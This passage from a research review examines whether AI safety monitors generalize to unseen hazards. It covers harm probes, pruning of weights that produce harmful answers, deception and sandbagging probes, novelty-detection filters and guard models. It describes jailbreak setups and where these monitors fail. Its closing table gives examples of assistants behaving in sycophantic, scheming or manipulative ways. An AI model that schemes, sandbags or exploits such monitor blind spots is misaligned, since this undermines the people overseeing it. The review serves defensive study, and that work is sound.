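A model with random weights can't have a concept of harm, so any similarity between its harm directions must come from the prompts. Maruyama and Pace compared this similarity across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. For each of seven harm categories from BeaverTails, they computed the difference between the mean activation on 1,000 prompts and the mean activation on Alpaca prompts.

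The seven directions never merged into one. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster throughout training, while privacy stayed well apart, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Much of this arrangement was already visible in the untrained model. It shifted most early in pretraining and changed little afterwards.

Maruyama and Pace also compared each category with a general harm direction, computed from all seven categories together. Privacy and hate speech were the furthest from it, although they moved somewhat closer when the model was first trained to follow instructions. The researchers conclude that the model has a shared harm component and lasting differences between categories. However, high similarity to the general direction partly results from how the directions are computed. Even if the mean activations for the seven categories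 and the safe prompts were equal in length and at right angles to one another, each category would have a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the general direction.

The detection signal came partly from the wording of the prompts. On new prompts from the same sources, the directions had AUROCs of about 0.9 even in the untrained model. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROCs for some categories fell to about 0.6–0.8 at early checkpoints. Those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewriting must have left some surface cue in place.

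Maruyama and Pace also tested on other sources, using the altered prompts from *False Sense of Security*. When they compared harmful prompts with cleaned versions that kept the sentence form, AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and rose with training. This is the best evidence in their study that OLMo learns something about harm that carries over to new data. When the cleaned prompts were also paraphrased, AUROC was high again early in training. Only the safe prompts had been rephrased, so phrasing now distinguished them from the harmful ones.

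These tests measure transfer from one category to a mixture of harms. Maruyama and Pace scored every direction on the same general sets, which may include the category the direction came from. A high score on AdvBench would be stronger evidence of transfer for a privacy direction than for a violence direction, but neither result would show whether the privacy direction detects violence.

A control in an earlier version of Maruyama and Pace's study gives another reason to be cautious about single AUROCs. They shuffled the safe and unsafe labels 20 times and computed a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but at later checkpoints the results varied widely, and some random directions separated the real classes well. In a trained model, the two sets of prompts lie so far apart that even a random direction can separate them if it happens to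 line up with the gap.

### Producing harmful answers

Recognizing a request for malware and writing the malware are different abilities, and the clearest evidence for a mechanism shared across harms concerns the second. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, then set those weights to zero. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a harmful answer, they computed

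$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

averaged over many answers. A strongly negative value means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They spared any weight that was also important for answering ordinary Alpaca prompts. The remaining set was tiny, at about 0.0005% of the model, or roughly 40,000 weights in a model with eight billion.

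To test transfer between harms, Orgad and colleagues used AdvBench requests from one category to locate the weights to prune, excluding any request that also involved the test category. For example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data if the test was on privacy. They then tested the pruned model on the test category in HEx-PHI, a different dataset, after removing requests that involved the first category. The test categories were malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content. In three models, pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others.

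This is a much better test than comparing directions, because it measures the effect on a withheld category. The controls are also good. Deleting equally many random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers. When the researchers tried to delete factual knowledge with the same method, both that knowledge and the model's ability to write harmful answers declined, so the method doesn't cleanly separate every ability.

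The table shows how much pruning on all the categories together reduced harmful answers to other AdvBench requests. The attack disabled the model's refusals and began its answer with a harmful opening. The StrongREJECT judge scored answers from 0 to 1. Pruning could lower accuracy on trivia questions by at most ten percentage points.

| Model | Harm score before pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
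| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.64 | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.66 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B after preference training | 0.64 | 94% |
| OLMo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 96% |

The effect was smaller on HEx-PHI, where pruning roughly halved Llama's score under the same attack, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruning settings may have differed between the two tests, but some of what the method removes is probably specific to AdvBench.

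The table also suggests that the shared mechanism depends on safety training. Mistral had no explicit safety training, and its harmful answers were hard to separate from its other abilities. OLMo's became easy to separate only after preference training, in which the model learns to favour aligned answers over misaligned ones. Orgad and colleagues caution that showing preference training was the cause would take a controlled experiment.

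If safety training creates the mechanism, the harms may share it because the model has learned to refuse them. A side effect of pruning supports this reading. Llama refused 2% of a set of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70% afterwards. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and pruning seems to have affected responses to harmless questions on related topics. A hazard that nobody had trained the model to refuse might not involve these weights at all.

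One mechanism also doesn't account for everything harmful that a model can write. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. Deleting the weights identified using one of these domains often reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on another. But deleting the weights for harmful answers, identified using AdvBench, had little consistent effect on emergent misalignment.

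### Recognizing harm after pruning

Orgad and colleagues found that pruning left the models' ability to recognize harm mostly intact. This is their most relevant result for safety filters, which need that ability. They asked the pruned models whether a request was harmful, forcing the answer to begin with a neutral phrase so that the models couldn't refuse. Llama still answered yes for every harmful request, but its false alarm rate on similar harmless requests rose from 2% to 32%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recognized 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 8%.

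The weights for recognizing harm and for producing it hardly overlapped. Disabling recognition in Qwen left most of its other abilities intact, but trying this in Llama damaged its general use of language. Recognition in Llama may therefore depend on many of the same weights as ordinary reading.

The three studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | Recognizing harmful requests | Producing responses |
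|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Accuracy of 55 probes | Safe responses after steering or removal |
| Maruyama and Pace | AUROC of seven directions | Refusals after steering |
| Orgad and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions after pruning | Harmfulness of answers after pruning |

Maruyama and Pace's steering results also show that a direction that can be used to detect harm need not control how the model responds. Steering OLMo's activations towards harm made refusals very frequent, but steering them away from harm reduced refusals only modestly from a baseline of 31%. They take this to mean that harmfulness is only one of the things that make the model refuse, which fits earlier work that reported separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

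Orgad and colleagues' success with withheld categories is therefore indirect evidence that a filter would generalize to unseen harms. It shows that a model can handle several harms in a common way when it generates text, but pruning does not show whether a probe trained on malware would recognize hate speech.

### Deception

Deception differs from the harms discussed so far because a probe has to detect something about the model's own response. Transfer between subjects looks easy in *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), which trained a probe on a small Qwen model's true and false answers to geography questions. That probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Probes trained on science or history did equally well.

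However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize this template. If so, it would transfer perfectly without detecting deception. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies in another test, the average AUROC was 0.82, which is still well above chance and probably a better indication of what such probes can do.

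In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three datasets with other kinds of deception. In two, a model conceals insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm what it did. In the third, a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs worse than it can. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 on the confirmations, 0.71 on the reports and 0.61 on sandbagging.

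The activations contained much more information than the role-play probe used. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary most. Probes that used only these components but were trained on the target datasets had AUROCs of 0.87–0.95, so the role-play probe had given weight to the wrong components.

To find out how well a role-play probe could do with the right components, they ran a search that used labeled examples from each target dataset:

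1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each of the 100 components, training the probe on role-play data each time.
3. Keep the component that most improves AUROC on the target examples.
4. Repeat until no component improves it by more than 0.001.

The search selected 8 to 15 components and raised AUROC on held-out target examples to 0.93 for the reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. This is the "best achievable" probe in the comparison, though a different search might find a better one.

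An operator facing a new kind of deception has no such labels, so Yoo and Skapars tried a method that needs only role-play data. A language model read the eight examples with the highest values on each component and the eight with the lowest, described what distinguished them, and rated how well the contrast would generalize. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice. They report the share of the gap that this closed:

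$$\frac{\text{AUROC with chosen components} - \text{AUROC with all activations}}{\text{AUROC from the search} - \text{AUROC with all activations}}$$

For the reports, this is (0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706), or 78%. For sandbagging, it is (0.662 − 0.606) / (0.832 − 0.606), or 25%. This method's AUROC of 0.66 on sandbagging is too low for a usable detector.

Simpler ways of choosing components failed. Using the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full activations. On sandbagging, using the components that best separated honest from deceptive responses in the target data worked worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that some components separate the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on role-play gives them weights with the wrong sign. Two kinds of deception can therefore share a subspace even when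 a direction learned from one doesn't work for the other.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose the subspace before looking at any dataset. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions in deceptive personas, such as "coverup operator" and "spin doctor", and honest ones, such as "whistleblower" and "fact checker". They averaged the activations for each persona and used the first three principal components of these averages as inputs to a probe. They did the same for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with personas such as "yes man" and "critic".

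The researchers then trained a probe on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested it on the others. For most pairs of datasets, probes using the persona components had a higher AUROC than probes using the full activations. The gains were largest where ordinary probes transferred poorly. AUROC fell for some pairs that already worked well and in some tests on the training dataset. Results with an 8-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

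The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona components helped mainly with transfer between clusters. The clusters could reflect two kinds of sycophancy or the sources of the data, since three of the five datasets come from a single benchmark. Some of the test sets are also very small. The smallest has 22 examples, and with 11 in each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11.

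Mahadik and Skapars also combined all the personas into one axis, which improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy. Of these deception studies, this comes closest to a test across different failures, but the axis included personas for both behaviours, so it is a test of named hazards, like Latent Guard's. Building the axis from sycophantic personas alone and testing it on deception would show whether it covers a failure that nobody had named.

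### Combining layers when the benchmark changes

A probe on one layer may pick up a cue that is strong only there. Combining layers could reduce this risk. Sim and Park (2026) tested this idea in *Geometry-Lite* on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, their method computes three measures of how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side, based on its distance to the two class means, its distance to the nearest training examples in each class, and a fitted linear boundary. It then summarizes how these values change across the layers in 39 numbers and gives them to a logistic regression.

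Sim and Park first trained and tested on all seven benchmarks, then left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested only on that one. The table gives average AUROCs. The second and third rows also combine all the layers, but use the scores directly.

| Probe | All benchmarks in training | Test benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference of means | 0.911 | 0.889 |
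| All layers, fitted boundary | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

With a fitted boundary, using all the layers instead of one adds only 0.013 when every benchmark is in training, but 0.047 when the test benchmark is left out. Combining layers therefore seems to help more when the data are new. Most of Geometry-Lite's accuracy comes from how far a prompt lies on one side of the boundary and for how many layers. Its more elaborate summaries add little, and movement from layer to layer contributes almost nothing to AUROC.

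The difference of means is the weakest method on familiar benchmarks, yet it matches the fitted boundary on new ones. Sim and Park measured the separation between average safe and unsafe scores, relative to the scatter within each class, on three benchmarks they had designated as hard in advance (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF). When one of these benchmarks was left out of training, the fitted boundary's separation fell from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the new benchmark, while the difference of means fell only from 1.06 to 0.95.

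The fitted boundary probably reflected details of the training benchmarks, including surface cues like those found in controlled tests. But a difference of means isn't always the safer choice, since logistic regression did better than it on Schwarz's matched pairs. The classes in those pairs differed subtly within a topic, whereas Sim and Park changed the source of the prompts.

Even the best method missed most harmful prompts on the hard benchmarks. A version of Geometry-Lite that used only the distances to the class means caught 37.5% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 29.1% for the full method. The training data probably included most of these kinds of harm, since the benchmarks cover overlapping categories. A test on an unseen hazard would have to remove one category, such as privacy violations, from all the training benchmarks.

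*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes SIREN, which combines layers by selecting individual neurons. It fits a linear probe at each layer with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest remaining weights. A final classifier then uses the selected neurons from all layers, giving more weight to layers whose probes performed better. This procedure favours whatever separates the training classes most clearly. In Yoo and Skapars' experiments, the components chosen in roughly this way were the ones that failed to transfer. SIREN's neurons could also fail to transfer if a surface cue accompanies the unsafe label in its training data. Selecting neurons from many layers wouldn't help if the cue is readable in all of those layers.

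## What open-set recognition shows about detecting the unknown

A probe that detects a shared harm direction can catch a stalking request only if the request resembles known hazards. A filter could instead flag requests that resemble nothing in its training data. Researchers in open-set recognition have worked on detecting unfamiliar inputs for more than a decade, mostly with images.

### Unknown is not the same as unsafe

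Kundu, Patil and Jaja (2025), in *Boosting Open Set Recognition Performance through Modulated Representation Learning*, state the problem formally. Every training label belongs to a set of known classes $\mathcal{Y}$. Test labels come from $\mathcal{Y} \cup \mathcal{O}$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of unknown classes and shares no classes with $\mathcal{Y}$. For each test input, the model has to name the right class in $\mathcal{Y}$ or report that the class is unknown. The model gets no information about $\mathcal{O}$ during training.

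A safety filter has a different goal. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all harmful classes, known or not, the filter should flag an input exactly when its class is in $\mathcal{H}$. The goals conflict on unknown classes that are harmless:

| Request | Ideal open-set recognizer | Ideal safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmless kind | names the class | accepts |
| Known hazard | names the class | flags |
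| Unknown harmless kind | reports "unknown" | accepts |
| Unseen hazard | reports "unknown" | flags |

This conflict can cause many false alarms, because most unfamiliar requests are probably harmless. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 unfamiliar requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 100, but it would also flag the 9,900 harmless ones.

### From OpenMax to contrastive training

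Scheirer and colleagues formalized open-set recognition in 2013. An ordinary classifier isn't built for it. The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each known class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of 15, 10 and 10 give the first class the same 98.7% probability as logits of 5, 0 and 0, even if the lower logits mean that the input barely resembles any class.

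*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) found that rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability helps somewhat, but doesn't stop a network from confidently misclassifying artificial "fooling" images. The paper's alternative, OpenMax, computes the average activation for each class and fits a Weibull distribution to the distances of the training examples farthest from that average. If a new input is unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax moves some of that class's probability to an extra "unknown" class.

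Much of the later progress came from better ordinary classifiers. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze et al., 2021) showed that accuracy on known classes correlates strongly with how well a model detects unknown ones. It used the highest logit as the familiarity score, which keeps the information that softmax discards. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) compares many methods on standard image benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs for telling unknown images from known ones.

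| Method | CIFAR10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | TinyImageNet (20 known, 180 unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | 0.695 | 0.576 |
| Well-trained classifier, highest logit | 0.936 | 0.830 |
| Supervised contrastive training | 0.937 | 0.796 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.956 | 0.836 |

The contrastive loss adds little by itself. When Kundu and colleagues trained their own contrastive model on TinyImageNet, it scored 0.829 and the ordinary classifier scored 0.830, so the gap in the table probably comes from details of training. On three harder benchmarks, where the unknown classes are other kinds of birds, aircraft or cars, ordinary cross-entropy training did better overall.

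Li and colleagues improve contrastive training by inventing unknown classes. They blend an image from one known class with the average of images from the others, which creates one invented class near each known class. When the loss only pushed known images away from these blends, AUROC on TinyImageNet fell to 0.710. It rose to 0.836 when the loss also treated each invented class as a separate class and pulled its members together. They argue that treating all unknowns as a single class distorts the embedding, because the unknowns have little in common.

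### The familiarity hypothesis

*Know Yourself Better* (Xu, Keuper and Kao, 2024) summarizes the familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022 to explain how such detectors work. According to the hypothesis, successful detectors respond to the absence of features learned from the known classes, so they don't need to represent whatever is new. A network trained on cats and trucks can reject a zebra because its cat and truck features respond weakly, even if it has no feature for stripes.

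If this is right, a novelty detector has two weaknesses as a safety filter. First, it can't distinguish a stalking request from a harmless question about medieval tax law if both produce weak responses. Second, it may miss a new hazard made largely of familiar parts. For example, a request for a birthday message that gets an elderly aunt to reveal her bank password would strongly activate features for birthdays and families, so it could look ordinary.

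A detector based on familiarity also depends on which features the encoder has learned. Xu and colleagues tested this with two small image networks. The first learned to distinguish blue circles from red rectangles, which it could do by colour alone. The second also had red circles as a third class, so it needed shape as well. Both then had to recognize blue rectangles as unknown. When familiarity was measured by the length of the embedding, which should be greater for known classes, the AUROC was 0.81 for the first network and 0.97 for the second. The difference was much smaller with Mahalanobis distance (0.90 and 0.92).

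The first network still kept some information about shape. Its softmax probabilities detected the blue rectangles with an AUROC of 0.98, which would be impossible if it used only colour. Each test had just 50 blue rectangles, so the exact figures mean little.

Xu and colleagues varied the number of training classes from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and kept the unknown classes fixed. Detection improved with more training classes. This fits their view that finer distinctions require more varied features, but the larger training sets also had more images and more classes similar to the unknown ones, either of which could explain the improvement.

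They also combined contrastive encoders trained at different temperatures, which emphasize different pairs of examples. On TinyImageNet, single encoders averaged an AUROC of 0.744 and combinations of three averaged 0.796. Part of this gain may come from combining several models, which often helps even when they are trained the same way.

### Mahalanobis distance

Many novelty detectors measure how far an embedding $h$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the familiar data. Ordinary distance ignores how widely the data scatter in each direction. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

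$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

With several known classes, the detector uses the distance to the nearest class mean.

Suppose that safe requests have mean (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 3 on the first coordinate, which varies with the subject, and 0.5 on the second. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each by its standard deviation:

| Request | Embedding | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
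|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmless request | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Stalking request | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Question about medieval tax law | (12, 0) | 12 | 4 |

The stalking request looks more typical than the common harmless one when measured by ordinary distance. Mahalanobis distance corrects this, but it gives the stalking request and the tax question the same score because it measures how unusual a request is, not the direction in which it differs from the others.

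### Fine-tuning can hide novelty

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether training a language model on labels helps or harms novelty detection. They compared pretrained RoBERTa with versions fine-tuned in several ways, including one that used a supervised contrastive loss plus cross-entropy. The table gives the AUROCs when novelty is scored by Mahalanobis distance.

| Familiar data | New data | Pretrained | Contrastive fine-tuning |
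|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts on various topics | RTE, texts from a test of logical inference | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| IMDB reviews, labeled by sentiment | SST-2, another sentiment dataset | 0.996 | 0.865 |
| Some categories of news | Other categories from the same news dataset | 0.550 | 0.877 |

In the pretrained model, texts from each source form their own cluster, so texts from another source are easy to detect. Fine-tuning splits the training texts' cluster by class, and texts from other sources then fall between or near the new clusters. In the test on newsgroup posts, a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts accepted none of the RTE texts before contrastive fine-tuning and 24.8% of them after it. Detection gets worse with more fine-tuning. With another fine-tuning method, AUROC in this test fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

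Fine-tuning does help when the new categories come from the same source. The pretrained model does little better than chance because it mixes all the news categories together. The exact figure for contrastive fine-tuning, 0.877, is doubtful because all eight contrastive results reported for this test are identical to the cross-entropy results, which suggests a copying error. A third fine-tuning method reached 0.876, so the benefit of fine-tuning is probably real.

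A stalking request typed into the same chatbot as the training requests is more like a new news category than a new source of text, so fine-tuning might help to detect it. But the news model had learned many categories, while a safety filter may have only two labels. In the only test with two labels, which used film reviews, one pass of contrastive fine-tuning widened the angle between the average positive and negative review from less than 1° to 136°, toward the 180° that class collapse predicts. Uppaal and colleagues didn't test whether an encoder trained on two labels could detect a new class from the same source.

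### Trust the Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies novelty detection directly to safety. Its filter, T3, learns only from safe text and flags anything that deviates from it, so in principle it needs no list of hazards. T3 uses three pretrained text encoders without fine-tuning them on safety labels, partly because of Uppaal and colleagues' results.

T3 first draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. It also draws a ball around each test prompt, which reaches the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. For each encoder, it then computes four features of a test prompt:

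- precision, which is 1 if the test prompt lies in any reference ball and 0 otherwise;
- density, the number of reference balls that contain the test prompt, divided by $k$ times the number of reference prompts;
- recall, the share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball (not the usual recall of a detector);
- coverage, which is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

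In a one-dimensional example with $k = 1$, the safe reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1 and 2. A test prompt at 2.5 lies in the balls around 2 and 4, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. A test prompt at 9 lies in none of them, so its precision and density are both 0.

Three encoders produce twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts. The model is either a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. A prompt gets a high anomaly score if its combination of numbers is unlikely for a safe prompt.

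Ganguly and colleagues prove that, as the reference set grows, average precision tends to 1 for safe prompts and to $1 - \alpha$ for harmful ones. Here $\alpha$ is the share of harmful prompts that fall where safe prompts never occur. If harmful prompts occur only in regions that safe prompts also occupy, precision can't detect them. Coverage can still reveal a difference in that case, because it also depends on how common safe and harmful prompts are in each region. With equally many reference and test prompts, its average over a harmful batch tends to

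$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-k\,r(y)}\big], \qquad r(y) = \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(y)}{p_{\text{harmful}}(y)}$$

which is highest when the two densities are equal everywhere.

This result assumes that every prompt in the test batch comes from the same distribution, but a harmful request in real traffic usually arrives among harmless ones. This matters because recall and coverage depend on the rest of the batch. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the nearest other test prompt to the one at 9 is at 9.5. The ball around 9 then has a radius of 0.5 and contains no safe reference prompt, so coverage is 0. If the nearest other test prompt is instead at 3, the radius is 6 and the ball contains the reference prompt at 4. Coverage is then 1, and the request looks more typical even though its position relative to the safe text hasn't changed.

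T3 relies heavily on its two batch-dependent features. On four benchmarks, it missed 0.1–1.6% of harmful examples with all four features, but 21–35% with only the other two, precision and density. A rare hazard with no similar requests in the batch could be harder to detect than these benchmarks suggest.

These miss rates apply when the threshold flags 5% of safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues instead describe the measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the filter catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers don't fit that description. In a test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 250 safe ones.

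### Does T3 detect harm or genre?

T3's results on 18 benchmarks range from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. With the support vector machine, its AUROC was 0.96–0.99 on six sets of toxic or hateful text and 0.96–1.00 on policy violations in five domains, such as programming and human resources. Results on six sets of harmful requests were much more mixed. The table compares T3 with PolyGuard, a guard model trained on harmful examples. The first two rows cover social-media posts and the others cover requests.

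| Harmful examples | T3 AUROC | T3 misses at 5% false alarms | PolyGuard AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 2% | 0.783 |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 4% | 0.879 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 17% | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45% | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 59% | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68% | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 88% | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 88% | 0.801 |

The Gaussian mixture did better on the last three sets, with AUROCs of 0.828, 0.728 and 0.679, but still worse than PolyGuard.

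The safe test prompts always came from the same kinds of instruction data as the safe training prompts, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The OffensEval test therefore compares harmless instructions with offensive tweets, and a filter that flagged every tweet would get a perfect score. The sharp drop on harmful requests, which look more like the safe data, is what we would expect if the filter were recognizing tweets. But the kinds of harm also differ, and an insult may be easier to recognize than a politely worded request for help with a crime. Scoring the inoffensive posts in OffensEval would help separate these explanations, but Ganguly and colleagues drew all their safe examples from the instruction data.

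T3 also learned quickly, reaching an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 safe examples. That few examples can hardly cover the range of harmless subjects people ask about, so T3 was probably using a coarser difference, such as genre.

Several of Ganguly and colleagues' other experiments bear on the objection:

- On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, T3 had an AUROC of 0.91–0.93. But for this test the researchers trained it on 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts. The result shows that T3 can learn to accept borderline requests from examples, not that it would accept them without any.
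- On Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, T3 had to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Genre was the same for both, and AUROC was about 0.5. This is weak evidence, because a rejected answer may simply be less helpful, and the researchers note that many preferred answers contain profanity.
- On HILL, a set of 46 harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and missed only two. Such requests may share phrases like "I am studying chemistry", which could make them stand out from the Dolly prompts used as safe data. Harmless questions in the same style would show whether T3 was detecting the disguise or the harm.
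- On WildGuardMix, T3's AUROC was 0.86–0.89 on the human-labeled prompts. The researchers counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, including those with a harmless label, so T3 got credit for flagging some harmless prompts.

T3's stable performance across 14 languages has a similar problem. A filter trained on English could flag a harmful prompt in Korean just because it is in Korean, as novelty detectors raised false alarms on Swahili in MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues. Testing the filter on harmless prompts in each language would control for this.

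Simpler detectors in the same study provide the clearest evidence that novelty and harm are different. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest, so in about three quarters of comparisons the harmful request was more typical than the safe one. Harmful requests are often short, ordinary sentences, while the safe data include long and unusual instructions. Conversely, when the researchers used mathematics problems as the safe data, nearly all detectors could separate them from harmless texts on philosophy, literature or cooking.

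### Adding malicious references

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that detectors trained only on benign data tend to mistake new benign inputs for malicious ones. To address this, their method learns a small projection of the internal activations of a model that handles images and text, then compares an input with both benign and malicious references.

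A simple score of this kind is

$$s(h) = d_{\text{benign}}(h) - d_{\text{malicious}}(h)$$

where each $d$ is the distance to one set of references. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose known malicious requests have mean (0, 3) and the same covariance as the safe ones. The stalking request at (0, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4 from the benign mean and 2 from the malicious mean, so its score is 2. The tax question at (12, 0) has distances of 4 and 7.2, so its score is −3.2. With a threshold of zero, the filter now catches the stalking request and accepts the tax question.

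However, the filter catches the stalking request only because it lies near known malicious requests. A new hazard at (12, 0) would pass, although a detector trained only on benign data would give it a distance of 4. If both classes have the same covariance and the score uses squared distances, it becomes

$$d_{\text{benign}}^2(h) - d_{\text{malicious}}^2(h) = 2(\mu_{\text{malicious}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}$$

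This is the Fisher discriminant, a linear probe. Adding malicious references therefore solves the problem of unfamiliar harmless inputs, but it makes detection depend again on whether new hazards resemble old ones. More flexible versions of the score aren't linear, but they depend on the same resemblance.

Hua and colleagues evaluate their method across types of attack, which is a much better test than a random split of the data. But this measures generalization to new attack styles, and different attacks may be attempts to obtain the same kinds of harmful answer.

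### What carries over to binary safety embeddings

Varied features would probably help detect new hazards too. A developer could label harmful training requests by type of harm and harmless ones by subject, train on these finer labels, and then combine the harmful types into a single "unsafe" verdict. This would push the encoder to keep distinctions that it could discard if trained on only two labels. The loss used by Qiu and Li instead pulls all harmful inputs together, which may help produce a general concept of harm but also pushes the encoder to drop features that could make a new hazard look unfamiliar. None of these open-set studies tests this trade-off on safety data.

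The link Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones is much less likely to carry over to safety filters. In open-set recognition, a model should have low confidence in every known class when it sees an unknown input. A binary safety filter should instead be confident that an unseen hazard is unsafe, and low confidence doesn't show whether an input is safe or unsafe. High accuracy can also come from a surface cue, as it probably did for Wang and colleagues' probes.

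Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest keeping the pretrained encoder alongside the fine-tuned one. The pretrained encoder could detect a new format or source, while the fine-tuned one might detect a new category of request. Neither would show whether the new material is harmful, so an operator would do better to send it for review than to block it.

Contrastive learning might make such reviews easier. *OpenCon* (Sun and Li, 2022) trains on labeled examples of known classes and unlabeled data that also contain new classes. It sets aside examples that lie far from every known prototype and groups them into new clusters. A reviewer could then inspect whole groups of requests and label the harmful groups. This requires unlabeled examples of the new hazard in the training data, so it could help only after the first such requests had arrived. A hazard that accounts for 100 of 10,000 unfamiliar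 requests might also end up in a larger cluster of harmless requests.

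## Safety monitors tested on failure types withheld from training

Feng and colleagues used their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to test guard models combined with novelty detectors on whole types of failure withheld from training. The guards learn by ordinary classification, with no contrastive loss, so the results are only indirect evidence about contrastive encoders. But withheld failure types are much closer to unforeseen hazards than changes of dataset or wording are.

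### A training set with known gaps

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed tests on "never-seen-before failure modes", although its first released test covered a new kind of AI system instead. Such tests are difficult to run on public guard models because their developers trained them on very large safety datasets. A guard model that flags a sycophantic answer may have been trained on thousands of similar examples.

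Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards by fine-tuning pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, each on the same 85,164 conversations with prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. They then built or collected seven test sets of failures that this training set was supposed to lack. The table gives an example of each and the recall of the guard based on Gemma 2 9B when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

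| Withheld type | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Asked how to return an item without a receipt, the assistant suggests lying and making a scene | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant showers praise on a user who claims to have murdered 13 people | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | The user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system | 46.3% |
| Scheming | The assistant's private reasoning plans to lure an angry driver onto the road shoulder without arousing suspicion | 37.1% |
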